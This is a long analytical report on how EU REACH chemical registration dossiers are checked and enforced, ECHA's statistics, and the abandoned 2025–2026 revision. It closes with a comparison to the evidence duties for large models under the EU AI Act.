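In practice, a company has a valid registration once its dossier has passed the completeness check. REACH's evaluation provisions let ECHA demand missing data but do not cancel the registration if the company fails to supply them. ECHA took this position in a paper for CARACAL, the expert group that advises the Commission on chemicals law. According to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*, ECHA concluded that under the current text it cannot revoke a company's registration for failing to comply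 with a final evaluation decision.

ECHA can end a registration on other grounds, including these:

- The company stops making or importing the substance on receipt of a draft decision.
- The company no longer exists.
- EU sanctions require it.
- ECHA finds that the dossier was incomplete after all and the company does not complete it. In 2017 it revoked four registrations on this ground.

According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency issued 206 decisions invalidating or revoking registrations that year, more than the 150 it had planned for. This number does not measure how strictly ECHA treats poor data, because refusing to comply with an evaluation decision is not grounds for either.

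Under Article 50 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a company loses its registration if it decides a study is not worth the cost and stops production when the decision is still a draft. If it instead ignores the final decision and keeps selling, it keeps its registration unless some other ground applies. A company can also lose its registration for leaving a field in the dossier empty, but usually not for filling it with a worthless argument.

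### Penalties under Article 126

Article 126 leaves member states to set penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". REACH sets no scale of fines, so each country decides how much a company may have to pay, whether a breach goes to an administrative authority or a criminal court, and whether inspectors can order a company to stop selling. In the peroxide decision, ECHA pointed out that authorities could penalise the company for the whole period in which its dossier had not complied, so submitting a study late does not necessarily protect a company from a fine.

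When a joint dossier fails, the registrants responsible for the missing data may be in several countries. ECHA notifies each country, and one authority may impose a fine while another sends a letter. An order to stop selling in one country would not bind a competitor that relies on the same deficient dossier in another.

Evidence on what authorities do about breaches is sparse. In the 2019 inspections of registration duties, they rarely imposed fines and most often gave written advice. Most of the breaches were missing or outdated registrations, and authorities may treat companies that defy a final ECHA decision more severely.

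ClientEarth's *Catch them cause you can* is more critical, though it concerns the rules on authorisation rather than registration. It examines France, Germany and Spain and objects to written advice or a formal notice being the harshest sanction, as it was in France even for the most serious cases. A company that then complies pays nothing. ClientEarth also requested official documents and found that, in federal states where the regions handle enforcement, the national authority has no oversight of it. If the same is true for registration, some governments could not say how many of the companies ECHA reported to them had paid a fine or stopped selling.

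ECHA's own indicator measures only whether it passes failure-to-respond notices to national enforcers without delay, which it did for 100% of them in 2025. Under its procedure, ECHA expects the missing data to arrive in an updated dossier after the member state has acted, but the indicator doesn't measure whether the data arrives. In Polynt's case, ECHA informed the Italian authorities in 2020 and again in 2022, but the General Court's summary of the background mentions no Italian sanction.

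### The follow-up results for 2024 and 2025

ECHA finished the follow-up evaluation for 241 substances in 2024, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). Companies had provided the requested information in about 70% of cases. ECHA referred the other 30%, or roughly 70 substances, to the member states for enforcement.

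Reports of ECHA's statistics for 2025 give the same number of substances as for 2024, 241, and the same split. This could be a coincidence, but someone may have carried the 2024 figures over by mistake. ECHA's annual report does not settle this because it counts decisions rather than substances. It gives 180 compliance check decisions concluded at the follow-up stage in 2025, against a target of 200, excluding follow-up to testing proposals. The 241 figure is therefore safer to use for 2024 than for 2025.

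The 70% covers only cases in which ECHA had found a gap, issued a final decision and waited for the deadline to pass. It leaves out companies that corrected their dossiers at the draft stage, and counting them would raise the share of gaps filled. It also leaves out every deficient dossier that ECHA has not checked. The remaining 30% are not all deliberate refusals to comply, since some of these companies may have stopped production, as Polynt did, or have a study running late.

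### Whether delay pays

Supporters of the present system can argue that it eventually produces the data. If about 70% of companies comply with a final decision and enforcers get some of the rest to comply, a ban would rarely be necessary. A ban could also harm companies and customers that weren't responsible for the deficiency. If twenty companies rely on one joint dossier and the lead registrant commissions a poor study, revoking all the registrations would stop sales by nineteen firms that didn't choose the laboratory and cut off customers that may have no substitute. The missing study might also have shown that the substance was harmless.

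The objection is that "in the end" can mean five or ten years, during which people remain exposed. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, calls the high level of non-compliance a major bottleneck that delays hazard identification and control measures (EEB 2025). The peroxide case supports part of this claim. ECHA normally notifies the authorities of the results after an evaluation, so that they can consider a stricter classification or a restriction. In this case, it put the notification on hold until it had all the data.

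How much a company gains from delay depends mostly on what it expects the study to show. By the White Paper's estimate, the Annex IX tests for the floor polish ingredient would cost €250,000. At 5% interest, postponing that expense for five years saves about €54,000, which is hardly worth a dispute with ECHA. But if the company suspects that the prenatal study will show harm and end the ingredient's use in household products, delay also protects its profits. At 500 tonnes a year, €10 per kilogram and a 10% profit margin, those profits are €500,000 a year, or €2.5 million over five years. If authorities fined one in ten such companies, the fine would have to exceed €25 million to make delay unprofitable on average.

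These numbers are invented, and a company also risks its reputation and lawsuits from people it has harmed. But they suggest that the incentive to delay is strongest for dangerous substances and weakest for harmless ones. A 70% response rate would be reassuring if the other 30% were a random selection of chemicals, but much less so if they included most of those whose makers expected bad results. We can't tell from the published figures which is the case.

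They also don't show how long the 70% took. Another count of deficient dossiers would do less to settle the argument than statistics on the time from a final decision to an acceptable study and on what enforcers did with each referred case.

Part of the industry accepts that the present sanctions are too weak. *Stepping up enforcement of REACH* (2021), by the chemical industry association Cefic, supports letting ECHA revoke the registrations of non-compliant dossiers, provided the law sets clear criteria and a sound procedure. Cefic expected this to put EU and non-EU companies on an equal footing. Companies that pay for their studies on time lose out to competitors that don't, so they have a commercial reason to want stricter enforcement. The Commission proposed such a power in 2025, and ChemSec (2025) welcomed the proposal.

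## More checks from 2019 to 2026

The Commission's 2018 review listed non-compliant dossiers among the most urgent problems of REACH. ECHA and the Commission responded in 2019 with 15 actions, published as ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*. They wanted to establish by 2027 whether each registered substance needed stricter controls, more data, or no action for now. ECHA has since reported checks on more than a fifth of all registrations, but much of the increase in that share comes from a change in its counting method.

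### The joint action plan

The plan covers 16,500 substances that companies had registered in 66,000 dossiers by the end of 2018. It leaves out substances used only as intermediates. ECHA and the Commission gave several reasons for the poor state of the dossiers. Companies had used far more adaptations and proposed far fewer tests than lawmakers had expected, partly because REACH's negotiators had strengthened the provisions against animal testing. Many of the adaptations had little scientific justification, and ECHA's staff needed a lot of time to assess them. Companies also had little incentive to correct dossiers after submitting them.

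The plan raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20% in each tonnage band. ECHA was to deal with registrations above 100 tonnes by 2023 and with the rest by 2027. It estimated that checks on 20% of dossiers would cover 30% of substances. It expected no extra staff for this, so it had to move people from other work on chemicals.

Since 2019 ECHA has also sent its decisions to all the members of a joint registration. A company that only bought a letter of access can therefore no longer treat a missing study as the lead registrant's responsibility. The plan acknowledges that this makes enforcement more complex, and it asks member states to assign enough inspectors to it. It also provides for yearly reports on how each member state enforces ECHA's decisions, and argues that national bans on selling the substance would make enforcement much more effective.

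Other actions were meant to speed up decisions. For example, ECHA planned workshops with the member states to settle recurring disagreements before they delayed individual cases.

The plan also asked industry associations to get their members to review dossiers before ECHA did, and Cefic ran a voluntary programme to do this. Such a review can help a company with many similar substances plan tests for the whole group instead of answering ECHA's demands one by one. The number of dossiers reviewed measures companies' effort, but ECHA would have to check a sample to find out whether the dossiers now comply.

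### Checks per year

The table compares the year before the plan with recent years. The 2018 figures come from Chemycal (2019), which reposted ECHA's announcement, and the 2023 figures come from JD Supra (2024), a legal news service. The 2024 figures come from Bergeson & Campbell. For 2025, the number of checks comes from ChemRadar and the number of decisions from ECHA. The figures for 2021 and 2022 combined are the five-year totals minus the later years. Those totals come from CIRS Group's *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations* (2026), a summary of ECHA's June 2026 review.

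| Year | Checks | Registrations covered | Substances | Decisions asking for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 286 | 286 | – | 211 requests |
| 2021 and 2022 together | – | Over 5,000 | – | About 530 |
| 2023 | 301 | Over 1,750 | 274 | 251 |
| 2024 | 313 | Almost 2,000 | 272 | 208 |
| 2025 | 214 | Almost 1,200 | 196 | 208 |

Between 2018 and 2024, the number of registrations covered by checks rose about sevenfold, but the number of checks rose by only 9%. The difference comes from joint registration, because ECHA now counts every registration that a check covers, and in 2024 each check covered about six. This count is reasonable for hazard data, which the members of a joint registration share. It is a weaker measure of how much ECHA has checked the information that each member submits separately, such as its own uses of the substance.

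The number of checks fell by almost a third between 2024 and 2025. ECHA's annual report for 2025 counts only full checks, of which there were 190, ten fewer than the already modest number planned. ECHA blames the shortfall on changes in its teams' capacity and IT problems. It also warns that it is receiving new tasks, on drinking water and batteries for example, before it has the staff and money for them, and that these tasks could crowd out its core work.

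Dividing the last column by the number of checks doesn't give a failure rate, because many decisions follow from checks that ECHA began the year before, and some companies correct their dossiers before a decision becomes final. For 2025 the division would give 97%, mostly because the number of new checks fell.

### Progress towards 20%

By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of all those submitted, according to ChemRadar. JD Supra reports that ECHA had already met its legal target by the end of 2023, when it had checked 21% of all registrations and around 30% of those above 100 tonnes.

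ECHA has checked a smaller share of registrations in the lower tonnage bands. By the end of 2024 it had checked 34% of registrations above 100 tonnes and 23% of all registrations. Judging by the numbers of dossiers submitted for the three deadlines, about 45% of registrations are above 100 tonnes. If so, ECHA had checked only about 14% of those below 100 tonnes, and it would need to check roughly 2,200 more of them to reach 20% by the end of 2027.

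That may be harder than the yearly figures suggest. In 2024 ECHA checked almost 2,000 registrations, but its running total rose by only about 500, from 15,000 to 15,500. In 2025 it checked almost 1,200 and the total rose by 600. ECHA had probably checked some of these registrations before, and it may have dropped lapsed registrations from the total.

The running total of substances is even less reliable. ECHA put it at 3,200 for 2009 to 2024, but at 2,380 for 2009 to 2025. Such a total can fall only if ECHA changes what it counts, for example by leaving out substances that companies no longer register. The two figures are 19% and 14% of the 16,500 substances in the plan, both well short of the 30% that ECHA expected to reach by 2027.

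### How long the rest would take

Depending on which total is right, ECHA has yet to check between 13,300 and 14,100 of the 16,500 substances. At the 2025 rate of 196 a year, checking them would take around 70 years even if companies registered no new ones. Companies registered 362 new substances in 2025, almost twice as many as ECHA checked, so at these rates it would never finish.

The plan therefore relies on screening to decide which substances need a check. Software first groups all registered substances by chemical structure and other information, such as categories that companies have used in their dossiers. ECHA's staff then examine each group and sort the substances according to what should happen next:

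- Some have a known hazard and enough data for authorities to start work on an official classification, a restriction or another control.
- Some are a low priority, because existing rules already control them well enough or the available data suggest little concern.
- The rest need more data, through a compliance check or an in-depth evaluation by a member state.

ECHA had grouped and screened 6,000 substances by 2024, including almost all of the 4,100 on the market above 100 tonnes a year in 2018 (IEU Monitoring (2024), reposting ECHA's announcement). About 60% needed no further action. Around 1,900 might need new controls, but ECHA first needed data to confirm the hazard for more than two thirds of these.

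This makes the task far more manageable, since ECHA could check 1,270 substances in six or seven years at its 2025 rate. If 30% of all 16,500 substances eventually need a check, as the plan assumed, checking those still outstanding would take 9 to 13 years. The checks would still end long after 2027, and companies need further years to carry out the studies.

Screening can also miss dangerous substances, because it relies on the same dossiers whose quality is in doubt. Suppose ECHA groups the floor polish ester with twenty similar esters that all appear harmless. It could reasonably make the whole group a low priority, and nobody would then examine the weak read-across the company used instead of a 90-day study. If the ester breaks down into something more toxic than the others do, ECHA might not notice. The plan provides for another look when new information arrives, but a company has little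 reason to produce it for a substance the authorities have set aside, so a low-priority substance may still have a non-compliant dossier.

If ECHA chose substances to check without regard to their likely danger, it would spend much of its time on harmless ones. ECHA checks about 200 substances a year, so screening seems the better choice, provided it also checks some low-priority substances at random to measure how many hazards the screening misses.

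### What the new data revealed

By the end of 2024 ECHA had issued over 4,400 decisions on more than 2,900 chemicals, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Annual Evaluation Report*. These include some on testing proposals and on member states' in-depth evaluations. It is much harder to tell how often the resulting studies showed that a substance was more dangerous than stated in its dossier.

ECHA's 2025 report describes three cases, each covering a substance or a group, in which the agency finished assessing the need for further controls after compliance checks had produced new data. In all three it concluded that no further controls were necessary. The new studies were useful because they settled a suspicion that might otherwise have led to unnecessary restrictions. These cases bear directly on how often new data reveal a hazard, but three are too few to estimate the rate.

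Screening has led to more proposals. In 2025, ECHA's assessments led authorities to add 53 substances to the public list of planned classifications, restrictions and identifications as substances of very high concern, compared with an expected 15. ECHA also looked more closely at six groups of substances that might need restrictions. Three needed no further controls for now, and the other three remained candidates for restriction. Of 119 substances that companies newly registered above 100 tonnes in 2024, or moved into that range, ECHA identified 18 (15%) that might need an official classification or a restriction.

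CIRS Group reports that the EU added or revised official classifications for 202 substances between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 63 were in the two most serious categories for cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. Not all of these classifications can be credited to compliance checks, because the process also covers pesticides and biocides, which have their own data requirements, and authorities may base a proposal on studies that existed long before any check.

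A useful measure would track each substance from ECHA's demand for a study to the result, and then to any change in the substance's label or permitted uses. Without one, we can say that the checks produced studies and that the EU regulated more substances, but not how much the studies contributed to that regulation.

### Great Britain since Brexit

Great Britain has had its own version of REACH since January 2021, with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in ECHA's role. Most British dossiers contain little data because companies could carry over their EU registrations, or notify their imports if they had bought from EU suppliers, without submitting the full data at first. The government has since postponed the deadlines for submitting it. For existing chemicals, the British system therefore resembles the EU's in the years after pre-registration.

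HSE has concentrated on "novel" substances, which nobody had registered under EU REACH before 2021 and which need full data from the start. By the end of 2024 it had received 82 such registrations and completed checks on 38 of them (HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)*). HSE requested more data in six of those checks (16%), whereas ECHA had asked for more information in 74% of its checks in 2018.

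This doesn't show that British companies prepare better dossiers. ECHA mostly checked high-volume substances of potential concern, while only three of HSE's 38 checks covered substances above 100 tonnes. Low-volume dossiers have fewer endpoints to fail on. Companies had also prepared the British dossiers recently, after regulators had spent years explaining what they would accept.

The British rate also rose sharply in 2025, when six of the 13 checks HSE completed led to draft decisions (HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*). In total, 12 of 51 checks (24%) revealed something to correct, although a company may still resolve a draft decision before it becomes final.

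The British figures are most useful as evidence on low-volume chemicals, for which the EU has published very little. By 2024 HSE had checked almost half of the novel registrations below 100 tonnes. Out of 35 checks, six led to requests for data, all in this group. This suggests that most new low-volume dossiers can pass a check. It is not evidence about the thousands of older chemicals for which Britain has yet to receive the data.

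### Whether the dossiers improved

ECHA now examines high-volume chemicals much more systematically than it did before 2019. There is strong evidence of improvement only for the dossiers on which ECHA has taken action. About 70% of companies supplied what a final decision required. The share of substances with a prenatal study has also risen in some tonnage bands, mainly because ECHA asked for the studies.

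Accounts of ECHA's June 2026 review differ in emphasis. Transition Pathways Platform's *Five years on* (2026), a notice on an EU website for industry, says, without giving figures, that the review highlights improvements in dossier quality. It adds that many substances still await full evaluation. ECHA's own announcement, as reproduced in Certifico's *Report on the operation of REACH and CLP 2026* (2026), lists the availability and quality of data among the remaining problems. CIRS Group's summary refers to "substantial non-compliance in many dossiers" and a follow-up backlog.

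ECHA now makes more requests for information per decision. It made 6,693 requests in 1,198 compliance check decisions between 2021 and 2025, or 5.6 per decision, compared with 888 requests in 274 decisions in 2018, or 3.2 per decision. The 2018 figure includes decisions on testing proposals, which often concern only one or two studies, and ECHA may since have chosen worse dossiers or read them more thoroughly, so the increase isn't evidence that dossiers got worse.

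The number of dossier updates appears to have fallen. The 2019 plan put updates at about 15,000 a year, while CIRS Group counts 45,189 for the five years from 2021 to 2025, or about 9,000 a year. Preparations for the 2018 deadline may have raised the earlier number, and one thorough update can be worth several minor ones. Even so, the decline is hard to reconcile with companies correcting their dossiers on a large scale without waiting for ECHA.

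Yearly failure rates still can't show whether the average dossier has improved, because ECHA concentrates on dossiers that it expects to have gaps. Full checks on a few hundred randomly chosen dossiers, repeated every few years with the same method, would show this. The German survey came closest to such checks, but its most recent dossiers date from March 2017, two years before the plan.

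## The attempt to make registrations expire and be revocable

ECHA cannot take away a company's registration for ignoring a final decision. In 2020 the European Commission promised to revise REACH, and by 2025 it was considering a power to revoke registrations and a ten-year limit on them. In April 2026 it dropped the revision. It never formally adopted a bill, so its plans are known only from presentations to member states and industry, summaries by consultants, and comments from interested groups.

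### From the 2020 pledge to the options of April 2025

The Commission announced the revision on 14 October 2020 in its Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, part of the European Green Deal. Kostić and Koekkoek, who followed the revision for the Dutch parliament, write in *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (2025) that the strategy put great emphasis on protecting people and the environment. The plans went well beyond deficient dossiers and included registration of some polymers, faster restrictions, and an extra safety margin to allow for exposure to many chemicals at once.

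The Commission consulted the public in early 2022, then postponed its proposal several times. In November 2022 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the impact assessment, the Commission's analysis of costs and benefits, and received only a heavily redacted version. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the EU's ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission handled the request.

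By 2025 the political aim had shifted towards competitiveness, which reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, had put at the centre of EU policy. The Commission now presented the revision mainly as a way to simplify the rules for industry. On 3 April 2025 it showed its options to CARACAL, the expert group on chemicals law, and asked for comments by 25 April. Commission officials told a space industry workshop in June that the options were still "under consideration" and that they expected a proposal in the last quarter of the year (Fabre, Beekman and Vitobello (2025), in *European Commission update on REACH with a focus on Space*).

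### The options for registrations

The table is based on H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*, a series of posts by a consultancy.

| Subject | Rule today | Option in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a registration | No expiry date | Ends after ten years unless the company renews it |
| Completeness check | When a company submits a dossier | ECHA could repeat it at any time and revoke the registration after a negative result |
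| Existing chemicals at 1–10 tonnes with only physical and chemical data | Registration stays valid | Full Annex VII data by a deadline, or revocation |
| Failure to supply data after an evaluation decision | Member state decides on penalties | ECHA could revoke the registration |

H2 Compliance wrote the posts with the help of AI, so they are not ideal evidence. But comments from industry and environmental groups confirm the ten-year limit and the repeated completeness check, and the Commission's June slides confirm the plan to allow revocation.

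### How each option would have changed a company's incentives

Suppose the company that makes the floor polish ingredient registered it in 2018 and relies on a weak read-across instead of a 90-day study. Today it can keep its registration indefinitely without doing anything, but under a ten-year limit it would lose its right to sell unless it acted. Every registrant would have had to reopen its dossier at least once a decade. That would have been a considerable change, because companies seldom update their dossiers unprompted.

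An expiry date alone would not have improved the read-across. If renewal involved only another completeness check, the company could have submitted the same argument and sold the ingredient for ten more years. EEB, the federation of environmental groups, therefore wanted ECHA to renew a registration only if the dossier complied with the law. That would have required far more staff. Renewing the 16,500 substances in ECHA's 2019 plan evenly over ten years would mean checking 1,650 a year, more than eight times the 196 that ECHA checked in 2025.

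The repeated completeness check, which ClientEarth's *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025) calls "long overdue", would have mattered most for dossiers from before June 2016, which only software had checked. It would have let ECHA recheck them systematically, though the polish company's weak read-across would still have passed.

EEB went further and proposed merging the completeness check with the compliance check, so that no substance could enter the market until someone had assessed the content of its dossier. It argued that separate checks had made sense when companies were submitting huge numbers of dossiers, but no longer did. ECHA told Kostić and Koekkoek that the two checks were too different to merge. Capacity would also have been a problem, since companies register new substances faster than ECHA checks them.

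Revoking a registration after an evaluation decision was the option aimed most directly at companies that defy ECHA. ECHA could have used it to end the profits that a company now earns by delaying a study it expects to go badly. Revocation would also have applied throughout the EU, unlike an order to stop selling in one member state.

A company could still have stalled by answering with another weak argument, as Polynt did when it sent ECHA a revised read-across. How long it could stall would have depended on how many failures led to revocation. H2 Compliance first described the trigger as failure to update a dossier after a decision, and a week later as "persistent non-compliance". The Commission's slides referred to "repeated" non-compliance. If that meant failing to comply with two decisions in a row, a company in Polynt's position could have gained years, because ECHA took almost 18 months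 just to reject the revised read-across.

ECHA would also have had to find the weak dossiers first. The threat of revocation might have led some companies to correct their dossiers before a check, but at ECHA's present pace a check would still have been far off for most companies.

### Safeguards for companies

H2 Compliance wrote that revocation would need a transparent process with procedural guarantees, but did not specify the guarantees. Kostić and Koekkoek describe revocation as a last resort. The Commission also considered a formal procedure for extending deadlines when justified. This would have helped the registrant of the organic peroxide, whose first rabbit study failed.

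Other options would have made it easier to correct a dossier. One would have let ECHA tell a company which adaptation to use, partly answering the complaint that regulators reject alternatives without explaining what they would accept. Another would have let new registrants obtain access to studies on structurally similar substances during the 12 years when the studies' owners can charge for them. This would have helped companies that had a plausible read-across but no right to use the source study.

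Joint dossiers were the hardest case. Revoking every registration in one would punish firms that had no say in the rejected study, but revoking only the lead registrant's would leave the others selling on the same poor data. Suspension, which Dutch environmental groups suggested as an alternative, seems better suited here because companies could resume sales once they supplied the data.

### The case for stronger sanctions

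ECHA wanted more power to revoke registrations, and told Kostić and Koekkoek that this would motivate companies to provide missing information sooner. It saw no point in further increasing the number of compliance checks, because the checks take a lot of staff time, companies need two to five years to build a new dossier, and those that fail to comply face no consequences. ECHA runs the checks, so its view is strong support for revocation, although an agency also has an interest in wider powers.

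Environmental groups agreed that ECHA needed the power to impose sanctions but disagreed on whether the options were strong enough. ClientEarth supported the new registration tools as a way to enforce "no data, no market". ChemSec wanted ECHA to be able to deny registration numbers as well as revoke them. It also suggested making it harder for companies that had not reported their uses of a substance to get exemptions from later bans. EEB's *CEFIC asks included in Commissions proposals shared during CARACAL 54 meeting* (2025) acknowledged that the Commission still meant to tackle non-compliance but called the measures weak.

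Governments were divided on the wider reform. Kostić and Koekkoek found Sweden the most willing to raise protection, while Germany and France had become more cautious. The Dutch environment ministry thought a duty to update dossiers within one or two years would help. Agreement was broader on enforcing the rules for imports. The Commission was considering audits of national enforcers and closer cooperation with customs. It was also considering a requirement for an operator in the EU to take responsibility for chemicals sold online, which would address the parcels that currently reach customers without a registrant.

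### The case of the chemical industry

Most of industry's criticism targeted the ten-year limit. VCI, the German chemical industry association, objected in *REACH Revision* (2025) that companies would have to register again or renew, might pay higher fees, and would face stricter data requirements each time. It called the result a "bureaucratic perpetuum mobile". Another industry critic called the limit a "bureaucratic monster" in a headline listed in Food Packaging Forum's *REACH revision plans under criticism* (2025).

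Part of this objection is convincing. A company with a sound dossier and no new information would have to renew its registration because other companies had neglected their dossiers. Expiry would also create a risk for customers. If a small supplier decided that renewal was not worth the cost, a paint maker might lose an ingredient that no authority had found anything wrong with. CEPE, the European coatings industry's association, therefore asked for a revision focused on simplification and predictability.

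Revocation was less controversial. VCI did not count it among the "particularly problematic" points, although it condemned all the options as more bureaucracy. Cefic had supported revocation in 2021, provided the law set clear criteria. But by 2025 it was much less willing to concede on other parts of the reform, such as polymers and low-volume chemicals. Dutch manufacturers told their parliament that deliberate non-compliance was less common than critics suggested and that there were no easy solutions.

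EEB's *Too little, too late* responds to the argument about costs by saying that, according to Cefic's own data, REACH accounts for less than 3% of the industry's regulatory costs. REACH is therefore unlikely to be a main cause of the industry's difficulties. But an industry-wide average doesn't show the burden on a small firm with many low-volume products, and this figure covers the costs of the existing law, not those of the proposed renewals.

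A narrower bill that only allowed registrations to be revoked when registrants defied a final decision would have avoided much of this dispute. The Commission instead combined revocation with provisions on polymers, new data requirements and changes to authorisation and restriction, so revocation depended on a package that industry opposed for other reasons.

### The negative opinion of September 2025

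Before the Commission adopts a major proposal, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the impact assessment. The Board rejected the REACH assessment on 26 September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). SETAC (2025), a society of environmental toxicologists and chemists, dates the opinion to early October. National Law Review reports that the Commission "issued" a first version of the proposal that month, but this was at most an internal draft.

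Accounts of the Board's reasons conflict. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025), a notice from the fragrance industry's association, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Commission had not sufficiently justified the proposal or assessed its effects on competitiveness. CIRS Group's *EU REACH 2.0 Faces Further Delay Due to Negative Opinion* attributes the rejection to unresolved risks to health and the environment, slow procedures and gaps in enforcement. These are largely the problems the revision was supposed to solve, so CIRS Group may have mistaken the Commission's case for reform for the Board's objections. IFRA's version seems more likely, but it is second-hand. In either case, the Board was judging the Commission's analysis, and it did not find that revocation would be unlawful or ineffective.

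Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* reports that on 21 October, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers that two Commission departments were assessing the opinion and that she had no timetable. The member states at that meeting called for the revision to go ahead. EU heads of government also asked for it that month, as a way to make the chemical sector more competitive, and the Council repeated the request in December.

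### The decision of 27 April 2026

Roswall told the European Parliament's environment committee on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not reopen REACH "at this point". She said, "At a point where we need certainty and predictability ..." (Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*). The Commission would instead simplify and modernise the law through comitology, in which it amends technical annexes with a committee of member states. It would also improve enforcement against non-compliant products and substances from abroad.

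VCI welcomed the decision, which National Law Review attributes to growing pressure from political parties and member states, notably Germany. This is compatible with the Council's earlier calls for a revision, since governments could want REACH revised to make it either simpler or stricter. Environmental groups had complained of unequal access. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a Corporate Europe Observatory count of 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, compared with 14 for civil society. Industry therefore had more opportunity to argue its case, but the count does not show which arguments changed the Commission's mind.

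The Council presidency then asked environment ministers, who were due to discuss the matter on 25 June, what to do next. In its background note, *REACH Regulation* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the presidency accepted that the conditions for a full revision in the short term "may no longer be met". But it asked which "legislative or non-legislative" measures could strengthen enforcement, so it did not rule out a smaller bill. Its evidence of a compliance gap came from the 2024 import inspections, whose figures would not include a company in the EU that had a registration number but was missing a 90-day study.

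### What comitology can change

The Commission can use comitology to change what data REACH requires, but probably not what happens to a registration when the data are missing. The annexes list the studies and the conditions for adaptations, so the Commission could add tests for endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones), require more data at low tonnages, or introduce a standard digital format for safety data sheets. National Law Review points out that such amendments can have major effects, as when the Commission added new hazard classes to the EU's law on classification and labelling.

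The rules on registering a substance and evaluating its dossier are in the articles of REACH, which only Parliament and the Council can amend, on a proposal from the Commission. A ten-year limit on registrations would need a new provision. So would revocation for defying an evaluation decision, if ECHA is right that the current text does not allow it. ECHA's position, as reported by Chemycal, is an agency's interpretation and not a court ruling, but a sanction based on a contested reading of the law would invite years of litigation.

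The Commission can make some changes without new legislation. In 2020 it used an implementing regulation to set deadlines for updating dossiers, and it could presumably tighten them. It could also amend Annex XI to require specific evidence in a read-across, such as measurements of how quickly the body breaks down both substances. ECHA might then be able to treat a dossier without that evidence as incomplete, which is already a ground for refusing or revoking a registration. It still could not revoke a registration on the ground that the evidence provided was unconvincing.

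Amendments to the annexes could also make the requirements less strict. EEB's *Debunking CEFIC's "Simplification" Agenda* (June 2026) criticises a leaked Cefic paper on changes that would not need new legislation. According to EEB, Cefic wants to give weight-of-evidence arguments a decisive role and allow more exceptions to the 90-day and prenatal studies. EEB objects that this would shift the burden of proof back to authorities, who would have to explain why such arguments were not good enough. Cefic says its proposals would reduce the administrative burden without lowering protection.

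EEB opposes Cefic, and the leaked paper is a lobbying document, not a Commission draft. But EEB's concern applies to any relaxation of the annexes. If the Commission made it easier to omit a 90-day study, the polish company's dossier might become compliant without any new test results. ECHA would then report fewer deficient dossiers even though it knew no more about the chemicals.

National parliaments have had little information about these plans. In a June letter, *REACH comitology process* (2026), a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives regretted that the Commission would make decisions without a transparent political process. It asked the Commission for its objectives, the provisions it was likely to review, the committees involved and a timetable. Two months after the Commission abandoned the revision, the Dutch parliament thus still did not know which annexes the Commission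 intended to amend.

### The ECHA Basic Regulation

The decision left in place a separate bill, the ECHA Basic Regulation, which the Commission proposed in July 2025 to strengthen the agency's governance and funding. It covers matters such as ECHA's budget, the appointment of its scientific committees and conflicts of interest. It would replace Title X of REACH, on the agency itself, but not the titles on registration and evaluation, so it does not include the missing power to revoke registrations.

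Several member states worried in late 2025 that they were rewriting one part of REACH while the revision of the rest was overdue, so they made it a guiding principle that the bill should remain compatible with any later revision (Council of the European Union). On 22 July 2026, after the member states' ambassadors met, the Council circulated a letter on the bill to the chair of Parliament's environment committee. Such letters normally follow a provisional agreement between the two institutions and precede the final votes.

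The bill could still affect dossiers through ECHA's budget, which depends partly on fees that vary from year to year. With steadier funding, the agency could hire more assessors and plan its checks further ahead.

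## Rules that ask AI developers for evidence, and their compute thresholds

Lawmakers have begun to apply part of the REACH approach to artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the largest models to produce capability evidence, meaning test results and arguments about whether a model has dangerous capabilities. The main trigger is a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training, while REACH's thresholds are in tonnes. The biggest difference between the two laws is that a chemical company must wait for a registration number from ECHA before selling its product, whereas an AI developer can release a model in the EU without waiting for any authority to respond.

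### Who has to produce evidence in the EU

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). At that level, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but does not have to test for dangerous capabilities.

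Developers must test models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely, harming, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk.

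The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the duties apply.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users, but it must show that the model belongs in the class. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must show that its model does not belong.

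Article 51 also covers smaller models found to have "high impact capabilities", and their providers must notify the Commission too. But providers of models below the threshold have no duty to run the evaluations that would reveal such capabilities. EU chemicals law had the same circular problem before 2007.

### The report on each model

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act does not list specific tests, whereas the annexes to REACH prescribe a standard study for each endpoint.

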